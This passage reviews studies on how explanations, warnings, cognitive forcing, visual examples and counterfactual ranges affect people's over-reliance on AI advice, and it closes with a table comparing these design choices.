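People can also catch errors without a warning, by noticing that an output is not what they expected. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026), 218 people rated how well six job applicants suited a position. They saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's suitability score. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five qualifications had affected the score.

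When a score was too low, the chart contained clues to the error. One chart showed that an applicant's final grade had greatly lowered their score, even though the CV listed an above-average grade. The researchers hoped people would spot such conflicts and correct the score.

People found the wrong scores more surprising than the accurate ones, and their own ratings differed from the wrong scores by about 27 points on average, compared with 15 points for the accurate scores. But the charts did not increase their surprise at the wrong scores. People who saw a chart gave ratings closer to the wrong scores than people who did not, while the charts made no clear difference when the scores were accurate. The charts also made people feel they understood the algorithm better (3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.58 without a chart).

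Hunsicker and colleagues recommend telling people about a system's capabilities and limits before they use it, but they did not test this. Their results suggest that a warning would have to be specific to be useful. Someone who knew that the algorithm sometimes undervalued good grades would know to compare the bar for grades with the CV.

Research on differential privacy suggests what kind of information such a warning should contain. Differential privacy protects people by adding random noise to data or to statistics based on it, and companies often explain it to the public in simplified terms. *Models Matter* (Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2024) found that describing how the method works was not enough to give people accurate expectations of their privacy. Labels that listed the privacy consequences were more promising, and combining them with a short description of the method led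 to greater trust.

This is only a parallel, and it does not settle whether stating where a metaphor fails corrects the wrong expectations the metaphor creates. But it suggests that a company comparing its safety check to an MRI scan should also list what the check can miss and how often. Describing the mechanism better would probably not be enough.

### Thinking first and cheaper checking

Another approach is to change when people see the AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested "cognitive forcing", which includes asking people to decide before they see the advice. In an experiment with 199 people, it reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and those who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than others.

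Later experiments were less encouraging. Sun and colleagues saw no clear benefit from delaying a model's reasoning, and Fernandes and colleagues saw none from hiding the answer behind a button. Sadeghi and colleagues found that bogus explanations swayed people even though everyone had answered first.

Deciding first may also make people reject good advice. Berger and colleagues found that this was already common when the advice contradicted people's own judgement. A design that commits people more strongly to their first answer could therefore reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

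Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they would gain by checking. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the way out of a maze with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard but the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. Offering more money for a right answer also reduced over-reliance.

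This account fits several other results. Zhou and colleagues found that people caught more errors in maths solutions when a diagram made the steps easier to follow. The bar charts for job applicants, which required people to compare five qualifications with a CV, did not help. Explanations of a model's internals are even harder to check, and most readers could not do it however hard they tried. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, a clearer layout would help only when it came with something readers could verify.

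### Pictures and similar examples

Mushroom picking is a good test of explanations because a wrong decision can be fatal. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2023), 328 visitors to an Austrian art festival looked for mushrooms in an artificial indoor forest, and an app classified photographs of what they found. Some visitors saw only the classification, while others also saw pictures of similar mushrooms and the parts of the photograph that had influenced the classification.

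Visitors who saw these visual explanations judged more accurately which mushrooms were edible and made better decisions about which to pick, but they did not report significantly more trust in the app. This is encouraging because it suggests that the pictures improved people's judgement rather than just making the app more appealing. *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, an online experiment with 410 people, had also found better decisions, but its explanations did affect trust.

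In a third experiment, *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, 501 people saw heat maps, similar examples, or concepts that researchers had linked to units inside an image classifier. This is one of the few tests of named internal patterns with laypeople, although the model classified images rather than producing text. Similar examples improved people's decisions the most, probably because people can compare a picture of another mushroom with the one in front of them but have to take the name of an internal pattern on trust.

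Visual explanations can help specialists too. The improvement among factory inspectors described earlier apparently comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024), which found that the median error rate was about five times lower when the AI explained its assessments. The paper also reports an experiment with 5,650 assessments of chest X-rays, in which explanations helped radiologists find lung lesions. Both groups had the skill to check the places the AI highlighted.

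### Ranges that would change the output

A counterfactual explanation tells people what would have to change for a system to give a different output. For example, an AI would have valued a house at €50,000 less if its living area had been 80 square metres. Giving a range, such as 75 to 85 square metres, shows people more about how the AI behaves than giving a single number. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared single-number and range explanations with 236 online workers who estimated house prices with an AI's help. Other groups saw either scores for how much each fact had mattered or no explanation.

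People who saw ranges made smaller errors than people who saw no explanation. They also chose the AI more often when they could later either leave the estimate to it or make their own. Single-number counterfactuals and importance scores had no significant effect on either measure. The paper describes ranges as clearly superior to the other explanations, but it found no significant differences when it compared them directly. The ranges also did not help people predict the AI's estimates, and they no longer affected reliance when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about a house.

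Choosing the AI was usually the better option in this experiment, because people tended to make larger errors on their own. But Röber and colleagues tested only one model and note that they would have to vary its accuracy to find out whether the extra trust was warranted. People who saw ranges might have relied just as heavily on a worse model.

### Comparing the choices

The more successful presentations gave people information that could differ between right and wrong outputs, such as a source that contradicted the answer or a picture that didn't match the mushroom. Arguments for and against an answer may do this too, but the evidence comes from a very small experiment. The video on word prediction made people warier of contradictions without improving their answers.

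In the table, "strength of evidence" refers to what each choice does for single outputs.

| Choice | Effect on right outputs | Effect on wrong outputs | Main cost or limit | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation alone (Kim and colleagues) | More accepted | Slightly more accepted | Fewer follow-up questions | Moderate |
| Sources alone (Kim and colleagues) | Slightly more accepted | Fewer accepted | Extra time, and most people never click | Moderate, with accurate sources |
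| Sources and an explanation (Kim and colleagues) | More accepted | Little change | Extra time | Moderate |
| Irrelevant citations (Ding and colleagues) | Not measured | Not measured | May raise trust without a reason | Weak |
| Explanation added to evidence in the same window (Warren and colleagues) | No clear change | No clear change | People read less of the evidence | Moderate |
| Longer explanation (Steyvers and colleagues) | More confidence | More confidence | No better discrimination | Fairly strong |
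| Wording matched to the model's confidence (Steyvers and colleagues) | Better separated from wrong ones | Better separated from right ones | People's own answers did not improve | Moderate, but simulated |
| General warning about limits (Ventura and colleagues) | Not measured separately | Not measured separately | May raise trust overall | Weak |
| Bar chart of reasons (Hunsicker and colleagues) | No clear change | Followed more closely | People feel they understand more | Moderate |
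| Deciding before seeing the advice (Buçinca and colleagues) | May lead people to reject good advice | Fewer accepted in the original experiment | Effort, and people dislike it | Mixed |
| Explanation that is easy to check (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Unclear | Fewer accepted | Works only if readers are able to check | Moderate, mostly from simple tasks |
| Heat maps with similar examples (Leichtmann and colleagues) | Better decisions overall | Better decisions overall | Needs something to compare | Moderate |
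| Counterfactual ranges (Röber and colleagues) | AI chosen more often | Not measured separately | No test with a worse model | Weak |
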